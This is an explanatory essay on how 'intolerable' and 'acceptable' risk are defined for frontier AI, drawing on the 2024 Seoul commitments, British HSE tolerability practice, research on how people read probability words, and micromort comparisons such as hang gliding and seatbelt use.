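# What "Intolerable Risk" Means for AI Systems, and How Acceptable Risk Varies Across Technologies

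## The term "intolerable risk" and where it comes from

An intolerable risk is one that nobody may run, whatever the benefit, until someone has reduced it. British safety regulators have used the idea since the 1980s, first for nuclear power stations and later for workplaces in general. In May 2024 the word "intolerable" also appeared in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary undertakings on artificial intelligence (AI). The British and South Korean governments announced on the opening day of a summit in Seoul that 16 companies had agreed to them, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The UK government's press release that day, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), also lists Zhipu.ai from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates.

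"Frontier AI" here means general-purpose models that can do a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most capable existing models. A model can therefore count as frontier AI one year but not the next.

### The Seoul promise

Each company agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in early 2025. A safety framework is a policy on which dangers the company tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. The full wording of the commitments is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in an archive of AI policy documents. Under paragraph II, the companies must set out thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". They must also check how close a model is to those thresholds, explain how they chose them, and give specific examples of intolerable situations.

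Under Paragraph IV, a company may continue developing or deploying a model only if it judges that the residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards, would stay below the threshold. If no safeguard can keep the risk that low, the company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

That is a strong consequence, but when it applies depends on where the threshold lies, and the text leaves that very open. A footnote allows companies to define thresholds by a model's capabilities, an estimate of risk, the safeguards around the model, the setting in which people use it, or other relevant factors. The text gives no number and does not define "severe". One company could set a risk threshold, which limits the likelihood and severity of harm, by writing that it will not release a model with more than a stated yearly chance of contributing to a thousand deaths. Another could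 set a capability threshold, which limits what a model can do as a stand-in for the risk, by writing that it will not release, without special safeguards, a model able to guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen. Either would fit the wording, and nobody could tell from the two documents which company had promised more.

Tech Monitor, a technology news site, reported that the signatories had not agreed on a common and precise definition of the thresholds. *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, a commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, welcomed the promise but called the placement of the thresholds "absolutely crucial" and hard to write commitments about. In the UK government release, Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, spoke of the need for international agreement on "red lines". The companies in Seoul agreed only that each would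 draw some of its own.

### Harm, likelihood, severity, risk

A harm is damage to something people value. Safety engineers have traditionally used the word for injury and death, then for damage to property, and more recently for damage to mental health and the environment. Habli (2025), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, notes that discussions of AI often extend it to discrimination, misinformation, loss of privacy and threats to democratic institutions. He does not insist that all of these belong under "safety", but he wants safety work to consider them where they are relevant. The definition of harm matters when a company sets a risk threshold, because a threshold measured in deaths would not count these broader harms.

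Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. Likelihood is the chance that the harm happens over a stated period or number of uses, and severity is how bad the harm would be.

Professional risk analysts often use "risk" to mean the probability of a bad event multiplied by a measure of how bad it would be, as Hansson (2004) explains in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*. Suppose a million people use a product, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of dying from it. On average, ten people die each year. Suppose a second product does no damage in nearly every year but has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing an accident that kills 10,000 people. Multiplying that chance by the number of deaths also gives an average of ten deaths per year, so the two products carry the same risk under this definition.

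The two products have the same risk in that technical sense, yet few people would regard them as the same. The first causes a steady number of deaths that a regulator can count and try to reduce, while the second may cause none for centuries. "Combination" is therefore a better word than "product", because the multiplied figure, though useful, doesn't show which of these patterns lies behind the ten deaths. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), made a similar point in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988). An estimate of risk has to state the probability, the event it applies to, and the severity of the consequences. Everyday speech tends to run these together. HSE observed that when a horse goes at a high fence and somebody says "that's risky", the speaker may mean only that a fall would be nasty, not that it is probable.

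HSE later distinguished hazards from risks in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001). A hazard is something with the potential to cause harm, and a risk is the chance that it will harm someone or something in a particular way. A tank of flammable liquid is a hazard wherever it stands, but the risk depends on how people store the liquid, how much of it there is, and who lives nearby.

### Safety as freedom from unacceptable risk

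If risk is never zero, "safe" cannot mean "without risk". The standard reference for this point is Lowrance's *Of Acceptable Risk* (1976), which grew out of a study for the US National Academy of Sciences. In a passage reproduced in EHS Today's *On Acceptable Risk*, Lowrance argued that since nothing is absolutely free of risk, nothing is absolutely safe, and that "there are degrees of safety" just as there are degrees of risk. His book covers measuring risk and judging safety in separate chapters, and this distinction is central to the book. In *Public safety*, a *Physics Today* editorial about the book, Davis (1976) concluded that scientists and engineers can estimate a risk but cannot evaluate safety. He argued that once they have made the risk known, the public or its representatives must decide whether it is acceptable, and that "safe" means they have decided it is.

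Habli, a safety researcher at the University of York, follows Lowrance closely in defining AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". The definition is useful because it doesn't demand zero risk and makes clear that a claim of safety depends on someone having assessed the risk. But it leaves open the hardest question, which is what makes a risk unacceptable. Habli acknowledges this. He calls acceptability a social notion rather than a technical one, and says that anyone judging it must ask to whom the risk is acceptable, and given what other considerations.

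This problem is older than frontier AI. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1984) wrote in *Acceptable Risk* that a growing number of public decisions raised the question "how safe is safe enough?", which was hard to answer partly because definitions were unclear and facts were missing. Four decades later, experts from AI companies, the nuclear industry and aviation met at the summit in France to discuss thresholds for AI. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, which describes the meeting, repeats the question word for word. The participants concluded that thresholds depend heavily on value judgements, and that expressing thresholds as probabilities can hide how much they do.

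The word "unacceptable" is also ambiguous. OSHwiki, an online encyclopedia of occupational safety, gives several definitions of safety, including freedom from unacceptable risk and freedom from risk "which is not tolerable". These are equivalent only if "acceptable" and "tolerable" mean the same thing, and British regulators distinguish between them.

### Acceptable, tolerable and intolerable

The distinction came out of the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear reactor. In his 1986 report on the inquiry, Sir Frank Layfield recommended that HSE publish guidelines on the levels of risk from nuclear power that workers and the public should tolerate. He thought that public opinion should underlie the evaluation of risk, but that the public had too little information to form an opinion. HSE responded with its 1988 document. In the 1992 revision, HSE recalled that this attitude, and the word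 "tolerable" in particular, had been new. Until then, people had mostly let experts judge the size of industrial risks, and some of those experts openly said that the public did not want to know.

In HSE's usage, accepting a risk means being prepared to take it "pretty well as it is". Tolerating a risk means living with it for the sake of some benefit, in the confidence that somebody is controlling it properly, while keeping it under review and reducing it further where possible. If the benefit disappears or the controls lapse, there is no longer a reason to tolerate the risk.

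HSE therefore refuses an industrial risk altogether if the risk is too great or its outcome too bad. HSE leaves alone any risk already so small that no further precaution is necessary. Any risk in between must be reduced until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means that reducing it further would cost grossly more than the reduction is worth. For risks of death, HSE attached numerical limits to these three categories.

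In 2001 HSE extended the scheme from nuclear power to all its work. It called the top zone "unacceptable" in its diagram and "intolerable" in its examples, but meant the same thing, so this report uses "intolerable" for both. Two of HSE's points matter for AI. First, a tolerable risk need not be acceptable to everyone, since "society as a whole" may be willing to live with a risk that some of its members would never agree to. Second, an activity in the top zone is ruled out whatever its benefits, unless it can be modified to reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons to keep it. HSE gives the example of the emergency services, who may have to run such a risk for a short time to save lives.

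British workplace law rarely bans anything because its risk is intolerable, and the few bans have rested on different grounds: the difficulty of controlling the risk, the existence of a substitute, and who would be exposed. Britain banned the manufacture and use of 2-naphthylamine in 1967 because it is a potent carcinogen that readily turns to vapour, so no control measure inspired confidence. Potters may not use glazes with high levels of soluble lead, which had long poisoned workers. The law could demand their replacement because manufacturers had developed glazes that released far less lead. The law also bars under-18s from certain jobs in lead smelting and battery manufacture that adult men may do. HSE attributes this ban to public concern about employing young people in such work.

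The Seoul wording resembles the British scheme, with "unless adequately mitigated" serving the same purpose as HSE's proviso about modifying the activity. It is unclear whether the word "intolerable" was taken from HSE, since the commitments don't refer to it. The Seoul commitments have only one boundary, whereas HSE has two, with a wide zone between them in which the duty to reduce the risk continues. Paragraph V requires companies to find additional mitigations as needed to keep risks below their thresholds, but no paragraph requires a company to further reduce a risk that is already just below the threshold. HSE would call that risk tolerable at best and would expect more work to reduce it.

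The commitments also differ from the British scheme in who makes the judgement. HSE wrote that final judgements about tolerability belong to the people who have to bear the risks, not to experts alone. In the AGORA text, the companies set the thresholds with "input from trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate". The companies also assess whether their own models have crossed the thresholds.

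### One risk, two verdicts

Whether a risk is acceptable depends on more than its likelihood and severity. An airline that exposed its passengers to the risk of death that a hang glider pilot runs would rightly lose its licence. Yet one can consistently call both the risk of hang gliding and the far smaller risk of a scheduled flight acceptable. If likelihood and severity alone decided the matter, a risk too high for an airline would also be too high for a hang glider.

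Whether a risk is judged intolerable must therefore depend on other things too. HSE observed that the same chance of dying this year from two different hazards does not mean the same to everyone, because people differ in their aversion to the hazards and in how much choice they have. It also pointed out that a dam endangers those who live close to it, while people further away share the benefits. Wimberly (2015), in *Acceptable Risk*, describes a town that protects one district from floods by raising it, which endangers people in another district by leaving it relatively lower. Healy (1978), in *What is hazardous?*, wrote that the main factors in any acceptable risk include the need for a compensating benefit and the fact that each group judges by its own standards.

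Put together, the judgement "this risk is intolerable" has at least these parts:

- Harm: what could go wrong, and how bad it would be.
- Likelihood: how probable it is, over what period or amount of use.
- Bearer: who would suffer the harm.
- Choice: whether those people agreed to the risk and could have avoided it.
- Benefit: what anyone gains from running it, and whether the gain goes to those exposed.
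- Comparison: what the alternative is, and how risky that would be.
- Evidence: how well anybody knows the answers to the other six.

Most of these questions are easy to answer for the hang glider. The pilot bears most of the danger, chose it, and gets the enjoyment. The Seoul clause on thresholds addresses only a few of them. It requires that the harm be severe and allows, but does not require, an estimate of likelihood. The footnote adds that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. Each company decides whether and how to address who bears the risk, whether they chose it, what benefit comes with it, and what it is compared with.

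## How vague talk of "safe" and "unsafe" ends a discussion early

Arguments about AI often leave out even more of these parts than the Seoul clause does. One person calls a model unsafe, another calls it fine, and neither names a harm, its likelihood or who would suffer it.

Suppose Ana and Ben are discussing a new chatbot. Ana calls it unsafe because she thinks it could help a novice grow a dangerous virus. Ben calls it safe because he has used it every day for a month without getting an insult or bad advice. Each assumes they both mean the same thing by "safe", so Ben offers his month of use as evidence, though it doesn't show whether the chatbot could help someone grow a virus. Ana points out that the chatbot answers questions about laboratory methods, and Ben replies that textbooks do too. Neither has said what would count against their claim, so no test could settle the disagreement.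 Ben can only decide whether to trust Ana, and the conversation ends when he has decided.

Agreement can end a discussion just as early. If Ben also says "unsafe", but means that the chatbot makes lonely people lonelier, the two will think they agree and move on. They will discover their disagreement only when somebody has to choose a safeguard, because a filter on virology questions does nothing about loneliness and a limit on daily use does little about viruses.

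Specialists also use "safe" in several ways. Participants at a US National Science Foundation workshop had no single concise definition, according to the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025). Some meant that a system stays within permitted states, as when a drone never hits the ceiling. Others meant that it withstands deliberate attack, or that the people dealing with it can understand what it will do and where its limits lie. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023) criticizes AI developers for treating a system as safe when it does what they intended, since such a system can still hurt people. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening on AI openness and safety, adds that a car safety standard may focus on the driver or may also cover small children, so the meaning of "safe" depends on whom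 the standard's writers had in mind.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, describes the same problem with "alignment", "control" and "AI security", and warns that unclear terms could degrade public discussion. None of these works measures how often a discussion fails for this reason, but they do show that unclear terms are common, even among people who use them professionally.

### When "safe" and "dangerous" are both true

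Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology, has proposed a scale with four levels of safety.

| Level | How safe the technology is | Usual rule | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody can use it safely | A ban | The most destructive weapons |
| 2 | Safe only with great care | Trained professionals only | Airliners, power plants |
| 3 | Safe unless the user is reckless or malicious | Open to most people, perhaps with a licence | Cars, prescription drugs |
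| 4 | Nobody can do serious harm with it | No special measures | Many household goods |

Suppose AI belongs at level 2 or 3. One person might call it safe because trained professionals can avoid the known pitfalls, while another calls it dangerous because a malicious user could do a lot of harm. Both are right, because they are describing different users. Crawford proposes drawing a line somewhere on the scale and asking which side of it AI falls on. For example, two people can investigate together whether a reckless amateur could do serious harm with AI.

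The scale also separates positions that people tend to lump together. Someone who expects even the most carefully designed advanced AI to take over the world puts it at level 1 and wants development to stop. A company that offers its model only through an online service, where it can keep control, treats AI as level 2. Someone who worries about a lone terrorist with a chatbot is describing a level 3 risk.

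Crawford admits that the scale is oversimplified. Accidents and deliberate misuse may need separate scales, and how safe a technology is depends partly on the laws and culture around it. The levels also rank how much care a technology demands, not how much harm it does. Cars and prescription drugs share a level, but we can't infer from that how many people either of them kills. Two people could agree that a model is at level 3 without knowing whether they agree about releasing it.

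### Manheim's metal rod

David Manheim, a researcher on AI risk, raises a more radical objection in *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe*. Engineers verify a product by checking it against requirements that it could fail to meet. Manheim argues that they cannot do this for machine learning models, and language models in particular, because nobody has written down what the system must do, what it must never do, or where people may use it.

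Manheim compares this with a metal rod. A manufacturer can rate a rod to bear a certain load for a certain time within a certain temperature range. Testers can then heat and load the rod, and it fails if it bends too far. The same rod may be acceptable at one temperature and not at another, and whether it passes depends on what the larger structure requires. Red-teamers, who attack a model to find its faults, can try a long list of known failures. But he says they have no standard, fixed in advance, for which results would count as failing for a given use.

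He concludes that without a safety standard nobody may call a model "partly safe" or "good enough for consumer use". He calls a model unsafe if a company releases it without saying what people can safely use it for, checking it against a relevant standard, and telling people not to use it for anything else. This last step goes too far, because if "safe" means nothing without a standard, "unsafe" should mean nothing either.

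Several readers objected in the comments. One imagined fitting the same rod to a car in two worlds, one with a safety standard for rods and one without. The car would be equally safe in both. The reader thought using the rod without a standard would be foolish, but only because the driver would know less about it. Passing a standard also means something only if the standard is reasonable, and any definition of "reasonable" will depend on another undefined word.

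Another reader pointed out that people can sensibly discuss when a grizzly bear is safe, even though there is no explicit standard, only information about how bears behave and advice on how to act around them. A third argued that people can recognise some kinds of danger without a definition and can try to provoke them. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, had tested OpenAI's GPT-4 in this way. This reader took ARC's failure to provoke dangerous behaviour as some evidence that such behaviour was hard to produce, even though nobody had written a full specification.

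Manheim replied that anyone who says a bear will reliably maul people already has a clear idea of how it is unsafe, and a way to check. He then narrowed his title to the claim that people can't call a system safe in a specific way if nobody can say what it would mean for it to be unsafe in that way. He was objecting to people who call a model safe when all they mean is "I haven't been convinced that it's going to fail and hurt anyone."

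The narrower version holds up against the objections. It requires only that a person who calls something safe be able to name the failure they are ruling out. It doesn't require an official standard, and it allows for a model to be safe or dangerous without anybody knowing. The bear example easily meets the requirement, and so does ARC's test, provided the testers say which dangerous behaviours they tried to provoke. Ben's "it's safe" doesn't meet it until he adds "from insults and bad advice".

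### How far the word stretches

Even when a definition of "safe" names the failure to be avoided, other people may not recognise the result as safe. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of very capable AI, gives such a definition in *What does it mean for an AGI to be 'safe'?* (2022). Following his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky, he calls an artificial general intelligence (AGI) "safe" if the chance that its release kills over a billion people is 50% or lower. An AGI is roughly an AI that can do most of the intellectual work that people do.

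A system exactly at that limit would kill at least 500 million people on average. Soares does not recommend stopping there. He thinks that building a very powerful AI that meets even this standard is most of the difficulty, and that people who managed it could then easily push the risk much lower. The AI must be powerful enough to matter, he adds, since a useless one would meet the standard trivially. Most people take "safe" to mean permission to go ahead, but Soares uses it for a milestone in a hard engineering problem, so anyone who heard only "this AGI is safe" would misunderstand him badly.

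Even the 50% figure is ambiguous. David Johnston, replying to the post, asked whether it was Soares's own estimate or that of a hypothetical person who knew as much about the system as anyone practically could. Two people could use the same definition and number and still disagree about whether a system meets the definition.

Others have stretched the word to cover milder harms. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) borrows an idea from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who noticed that words for harm tend to widen in meaning over time. "Bullying" once meant repeated, intentional aggression by a stronger child against a weaker one. It then spread to new kinds of thing, such as the behaviour of adults at work and messages online, which Haslam calls horizontal creep. It also spread to milder cases, such as acts that were neither repeated nor intended, which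 he calls vertical creep.

Fearnley and Habli find that, in talk about AI, "safety" has spread horizontally from the harms that safety engineers traditionally count to social harms such as discrimination, and also to human extinction. For example, the discussion paper for the 2023 AI Safety Summit listed bias and disruption to labour markets among its concerns. They find that the word has also spread vertically, to mood, loneliness and dependence on chatbots.

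The two authors do not say whether this broader meaning of "safety" is progress. They credit it with making people look for harms that narrow technical tests miss. They also think it could improve safety cases, the structured arguments by which a developer shows that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. With so many possible harms to consider, a developer has to say which ones it has dealt with and for whom. The drawbacks they list include quarrels within the field and a word that may come to mean very little. After the 2023 summit, the philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti asked readers to imagine the US workplace safety agency also having to prevent discrimination and retain laid-off workers.

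A system is safe only if every relevant risk is acceptable, so one unacceptable risk is enough to make it unsafe. Each harm that people add to the list therefore makes "unsafe" easier to defend and "safe" harder. A critic can nearly always make some valid objection, and can always raise another danger after the developer has dealt with one, though both may be arguing honestly.

### What people hear in "likely" and "unlikely"

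So far the evidence for misunderstanding has been anecdotal, but psychologists have run experiments on probability words, which are simpler than "safe". Many of these experiments use the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which defines "very likely" as a chance above 90% and "very unlikely" as a chance below 10%.

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, gave 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report. The volunteers gave their best estimate of the probability each sentence was meant to convey, and the lowest and highest values they thought consistent with it. One group saw the sentences alone. A second could click to see the official table of meanings. A third saw the official numerical range beside every probability word, and a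 fourth saw a narrower range. The table shows the median best estimates, first for the two groups that saw only words in the sentences and then for the two that also saw numbers.

| Word | Official meaning | Words only | Words and numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

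Without numbers, the median reader did not distinguish between "unlikely" and "very unlikely". Readers also disagreed widely. A quarter of the volunteers took "very likely", in a sentence about past temperatures, to mean less than 70%. The official table barely helped. Only 3% of people without it gave a range for "very likely" that was entirely above 90%, compared with 6% of those who could consult it. Putting numbers in the sentence itself worked better, but 41% of best estimates still fell outside the official range, down from 53%.

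A larger study found the same pattern in 17 languages. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes almost 11,000 responses from 25 samples, with eight sentences each, and in every sample people read the words as closer to 50% than the panel intended. Verma, Howgego and Padma, writing for SciDev.Net, report that 27% of those who saw only words understood the intended meaning, compared with 40% of those who also saw numbers. Budescu told them that people's own views of the climate may have affected their answers. Some of the gap may therefore reflect what readers believed about the events, which the experiments cannot fully separate from how they understood the words.

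Experts also disagree about what "likely" means. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* describes a study in Scotland in which 10 of 19 professional avalanche forecasters took it to mean 50% or less. One thought "triggering is likely" meant that 8 slopes in 100 would avalanche. People who use the forecasts took "likely" to mean anything from below 10% to 100%. Official scales differ too. The US intelligence guidelines tested in *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) define "very unlikely" as 5 to 20%, while the IPCC sets an upper limit of 10%.

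Budescu and colleagues call the underlying problem an "illusion of communication". People assume that everyone interprets words like "very likely" as they do, so they see no reason to ask. Ana and Ben have the same problem with "unsafe", but that word leaves more to guess. When a speaker calls an event "very likely", the listener has to guess only the probability. With "unsafe", the listener also has to guess which harm the speaker means and how much risk the speaker would accept. People probably agree no better about "unsafe" than about "very likely", though these experiments did not test that.

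### In defence of vague words

Vague words can be useful. The experts who write IPCC reports often disagree about a probability, but they can all accept a word like "likely". The word also indicates that the evidence is too complicated to sum up in a single figure. Vagueness probably helped the Seoul commitments too. It is hard to imagine 16 companies from several continents agreeing within months on a maximum number of deaths per year, but they could all promise to avoid "intolerable" risks. If the companies later have to explain what they meant, that promise may be more useful than a precise one that nobody signs.

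A vague word can also have clear cases. Nobody can say exactly how many hairs a man must lose to be bald, but some men are clearly bald. One of Manheim's readers observed that if a system killed 99% of life on Earth within ten years, nearly everyone would call it unsafe without further specification. Anyone who believes a system might do this can call it unsafe without first defining the word for milder cases, though they still need to give evidence for that belief.

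People can also use requests for definitions to end a discussion. Every definition contains more words, and someone who doesn't want to hear the answer can ask for each of those to be defined too. Budescu and colleagues note that some critics of the IPCC used the uncertainty in its findings as an excuse to dismiss them altogether. A company could likewise dismiss anyone who warned about its model by insisting on a probability that nobody could yet supply.

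Replacing the word "safety" may not help either. Soares dislikes it because people hear it as a call to avoid all risk, or to build something harmless and useless. ThomasW, a commenter, answered that Soares's alternative, producing near-optimal outcomes in the long term, would mean even less to most AI researchers, who would read into it whatever they already wanted to do. "Safety" at least brings to mind AI systems causing harm that nobody intended.

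These are good reasons to let people use a vague word when they start a conversation or sign a declaration, but they are much weaker when somebody has to decide whether to release a particular model. The signatories who agreed on "intolerable" without agreeing on its meaning have only postponed their disagreement, which will return when a model comes close to somebody's threshold.

### Rewriting "this model is unsafe"

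In 1990, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC discouraged the use of "safety" as a descriptive adjective, as in "safety helmet", because they thought it added no useful information and readers would probably take it as a guarantee. They recommended replacing it with more specific wording wherever possible.

Ana can do the same with "this model is unsafe". The figures here are invented.

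- Harm: the model could help somebody start an outbreak that kills at least 1,000 people.
- Bearer: the dead would be members of the public, most of whom had never used the model.
- Likelihood: the chance of such an outbreak is 1 in 2,000.
- Period: this is the chance during the first year after release.
- Comparison: without the model, but with search engines and the AI models already available, the chance over the same year would be 1 in 10,000.
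- Evidence: in a trial, novices with the model completed more steps of a harmless stand-in procedure than novices without it. A panel of specialists then estimated how often anyone would attempt the real thing and succeed. Their estimates of the yearly chance with the model ran from 1 in 500 to 1 in 8,000.

Ana's full claim is that releasing the model would make a deadly outbreak about five times as likely over the next year, from a low starting point, and that this estimate is rough. Ben can now disagree in several ways. He might say that the stand-in procedure was much easier than the real one, or that the panel overestimated how many people would try. He might say that a rival model already on the market gives the same help, so the comparison is wrong and the added risk may be close to zero. He might also accept every figure and think the model's benefits justify the risk. Ana can investigate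 or argue about each reply, and Ben doesn't have to take her word for her claim.

He also needs to state his own worry specifically. He could claim that among 1,000 lonely adults who talk to the chatbot daily for six months, 30 more will develop depression than among 1,000 similar adults who don't use it, and name the study he bases this on. It would then be obvious that both claims could be true of the same model and that they need different tests.

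The harm needs to be worded as carefully as the number. Budescu and colleagues cite a "large abrupt transition" in ocean circulation that the IPCC called "very unlikely". Readers might disagree about how unlikely that is, or about what counts as large and abrupt. They advise defining the event first and keeping probabilities mainly for unambiguous events. Ana would have the same problem with "a severe outbreak", so she needs the figure of 1,000 deaths.

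They also recommend that a statement be no more precise than the evidence for it. If the panel had no basis for an estimate, Ana should not give a figure of 1 in 2,000 to fill the gap. She can say that nobody has a sound estimate, describe the trial result, and name the finding that would make her withdraw the warning. This tells Ben less than a probability would, but he can still look for that finding.

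Even in the full version, Ana does not say that the risk is intolerable. To make that claim, she would have to add whether the people exposed had any choice, what they would get in return, and how much risk she thinks that justifies.

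## Hang gliding, seatbelts and what a risk figure leaves out

People often judge whether a risk is too high by comparing it with risks they already run. The comparison needs a shared unit, and for sudden death the usual one is the micromort, a one-in-a-million chance of dying. Ronald Howard, a decision analyst at Stanford University, proposed it in the 1970s. Spiegelhalter and Pearson (2010), in *Understanding uncertainty*, compare one micromort to a game in which someone tosses 20 coins and dies if they all land heads. They also estimate the risk of an ordinary day at roughly one micromort per person, because accidents, murders, suicides and other external causes killed about 18,000 of the 54 million people in England and Wales in 2008.

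The table gives four examples. The figures for the hang-gliding flight, the anaesthetic and the air journey come from an appendix to HSE's 2001 document on its approach to tolerable risk.

| Activity | Micromorts | Data |
|---|---|---|
| One hang-gliding flight | 8.6 | England and Wales, 1997–2000 |
| One surgical anaesthetic | 5.4 | Great Britain, 1987 |
| 230 miles by car | About 1 | Widely quoted, original data unclear |
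| One passenger journey by air | 0.008 | UK, 1991–2000 |

Other sources give different values. Spiegelhalter and Pearson quote 10 micromorts for a general anaesthetic, excluding the operation itself, which is nearly twice HSE's figure. The Salt Lake Tribune's *How deadly are various activities?* gives about 240 miles of driving per micromort, while Keage and Loetscher (2018) use 333 miles in *Estimating everyday risk*.

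The air figures differ most. Keage and Loetscher allow 7,500 miles by airliner per micromort, so a 3,750-mile flight would carry 0.5 micromorts, about 60 times HSE's figure for a journey. Fatal crashes are so rare that the answer depends heavily on which airlines and years somebody counts. It also depends on whether they count fatal accidents or deaths. Britain's aviation regulator, the CAA, reported 0.3 fatal accidents per million flights by large UK public transport aeroplanes between 2000 and 2009. Only five people on board died in that decade, so if the average flight carried 100 people, each of them ran a risk of about 0.004 micromorts, not the 0.3 you might infer from the accident rate.

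### Flights, years and careers

HSE had no count of hang-gliding flights, so it estimated the risk per flight by assuming that each member of the British Hang Gliding and Paragliding Association flew 50 times a year. Multiplying the per-flight risk by 50 recovers the yearly risk, which is about 1 in 2,300, or 431 micromorts.

A later study found nearly the same yearly rate. Feletti, Aliverti and colleagues (2017), in *Incidents and injuries in foot launched flying extreme sports*, analysed the association's accident reports from September 2000 to September 2014 and calculated 40.4 deaths per 100,000 hang-glider pilots per year, or 404 micromorts. Dividing 404 by 8.6 micromorts per flight gives 47 flights a year, which mostly just recovers HSE's assumption of 50. The study therefore provides no independent evidence about the danger of a flight. If pilots flew 25 times a year, each flight would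 carry about 17 micromorts.

Even the yearly rate is rough. It comes from only eight deaths in 14 years, so a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 17 to 80 per 100,000. The rate may also be higher elsewhere. USC Story Space's *The Risks and Rewards of Hang Gliding* reports about three deaths a year in the United States and slightly under 3,000 members of the national association in 2017. That would be around 1,000 micromorts per member per year, although the deaths and the membership figure don't cover exactly the same period.

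A sport can look very dangerous or only moderately dangerous, depending on the unit. One glide is about 200 times as risky as a 10-mile drive. But people drive far more often than pilots fly, and the Salt Lake Tribune puts the average American's yearly risk from driving at about 100 micromorts. The British pilot's yearly risk from gliding is only about four times that. Over 30 years of flying, the pilot's risk adds up to about 12,000 micromorts, or a 1.2% chance of death.

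These figures can all be correct, and the best one to use depends on the decision. Spiegelhalter and Pearson measure leisure risks per outing because they think this reflects the choices people make. A pilot deciding whether to fly this afternoon needs the per-outing figure, while someone deciding whether to take up the sport needs the yearly or lifetime one.

None of these figures is any particular pilot's risk, because an average covers both cautious and reckless people. Adjusting it for one person quickly turns into guesswork. *Conceptualising morally permissible risk imposition without quantified individual risks* gives the example of a dog owner who starts from a national average risk of 0.00000137 per hour of dog walking. The owner multiplies this by ten because the dog is a pit bull and by two because the area is densely populated, then divides by five for their own experience, by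 two for the dog's mild temper and by two again for the leash. These guesses cancel out, so the owner ends up back at the national average without knowing whether any of the adjustments was right.

Micromorts also measure only the risk of death. In the British data, 207 hang-gliding incidents caused injuries and eight caused deaths, so anyone looking only at micromorts would miss most of the harm.

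### One trip without a seatbelt

Hang gliding is legal in Britain, but a driver who doesn't wear a seatbelt can be fined. The driver's extra risk is far smaller than the hang glider pilot's.

NHTSA, the US road safety agency, estimates that a seatbelt cuts the risk of death by 45% for people in the front seat of a car, and by 60% in a light truck. At 230 miles per micromort, a 10-mile car trip carries 0.043 micromorts. Most people now wear belts, so we can treat this as the risk with a belt, which is 55% of the risk without one. The unbelted risk is therefore 0.043 ÷ 0.55, or 0.079 micromorts, so leaving the belt off adds about 0.036 micromorts.

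One hang-gliding flight carries about 240 times as much risk as that, or about 350 times using Keage and Loetscher's figure of 333 miles per micromort. The exact number doesn't matter much, since both ratios are in the hundreds.

The calculation probably understates the risk for people who don't wear seatbelts, because they also differ from other drivers in other ways. NHTSA's *Seat Belt Use in 2025* (2026) estimates that 91.3% of adults in front seats wore belts during daylight, almost the same as the year before. If belted and unbelted people were otherwise alike, the unbelted would account for 15 to 20% of front-seat deaths. Traffic Safety Marketing, a US government site for road safety campaigns, puts their actual share in 2024 at 47%. The gap may be partly because the survey covers only daylight, and 56% of those who died at night were unbelted. People who don't buckle up probably also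 drive more dangerously.

### Forty thousand trips

A few hundredths of a micromort gives people very little reason to act, and few Americans wore seatbelts in the 1970s. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage*, argued that not wearing them was partly reasonable. They estimated that about one trip in 3.5 million ended in a death and one in 100,000 in a disabling injury. On a safe trip, wearing a belt is a bother with no tangible benefit, so nearly every trip rewards people for skipping it.

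The three psychologists had seen similar behaviour in a farm management game in which players could buy insurance. Each policy cost $500 and covered an average loss of $495, but the losses differed in size and likelihood. When the chance of a $1,980 loss was 25%, 73% of players bought insurance. When the chance of a $247,500 loss was 0.2%, only 33% did, although they would have lost the farm if it had happened.

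Slovic and his co-authors thought a longer period might change people's minds about belts. An average American then made about 800 car trips a year, or 40,000 in 50 years. The chance of surviving them all is the chance of surviving one trip, multiplied by itself 40,000 times. The chance of dying on at least one is therefore:

1 − (1 − 1/3,500,000)^40,000 ≈ 0.01

Over a lifetime of driving, a 1 in 3.5 million risk of death per trip becomes 1 in 100. The same calculation gives about a one in three chance of a disabling injury.

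They tested this on 79 volunteers, mostly students, who had answered an advertisement in the University of Oregon's newspaper. One randomly assigned group saw the figures for a single trip, and the other saw those for 40,000 trips. In the single-trip group, 10% expected the information to change their belt use, while 39% of the 40,000-trip group expected to wear belts more. Support for a law requiring belts or air bags was 54% in the single-trip group and 78% in the other.

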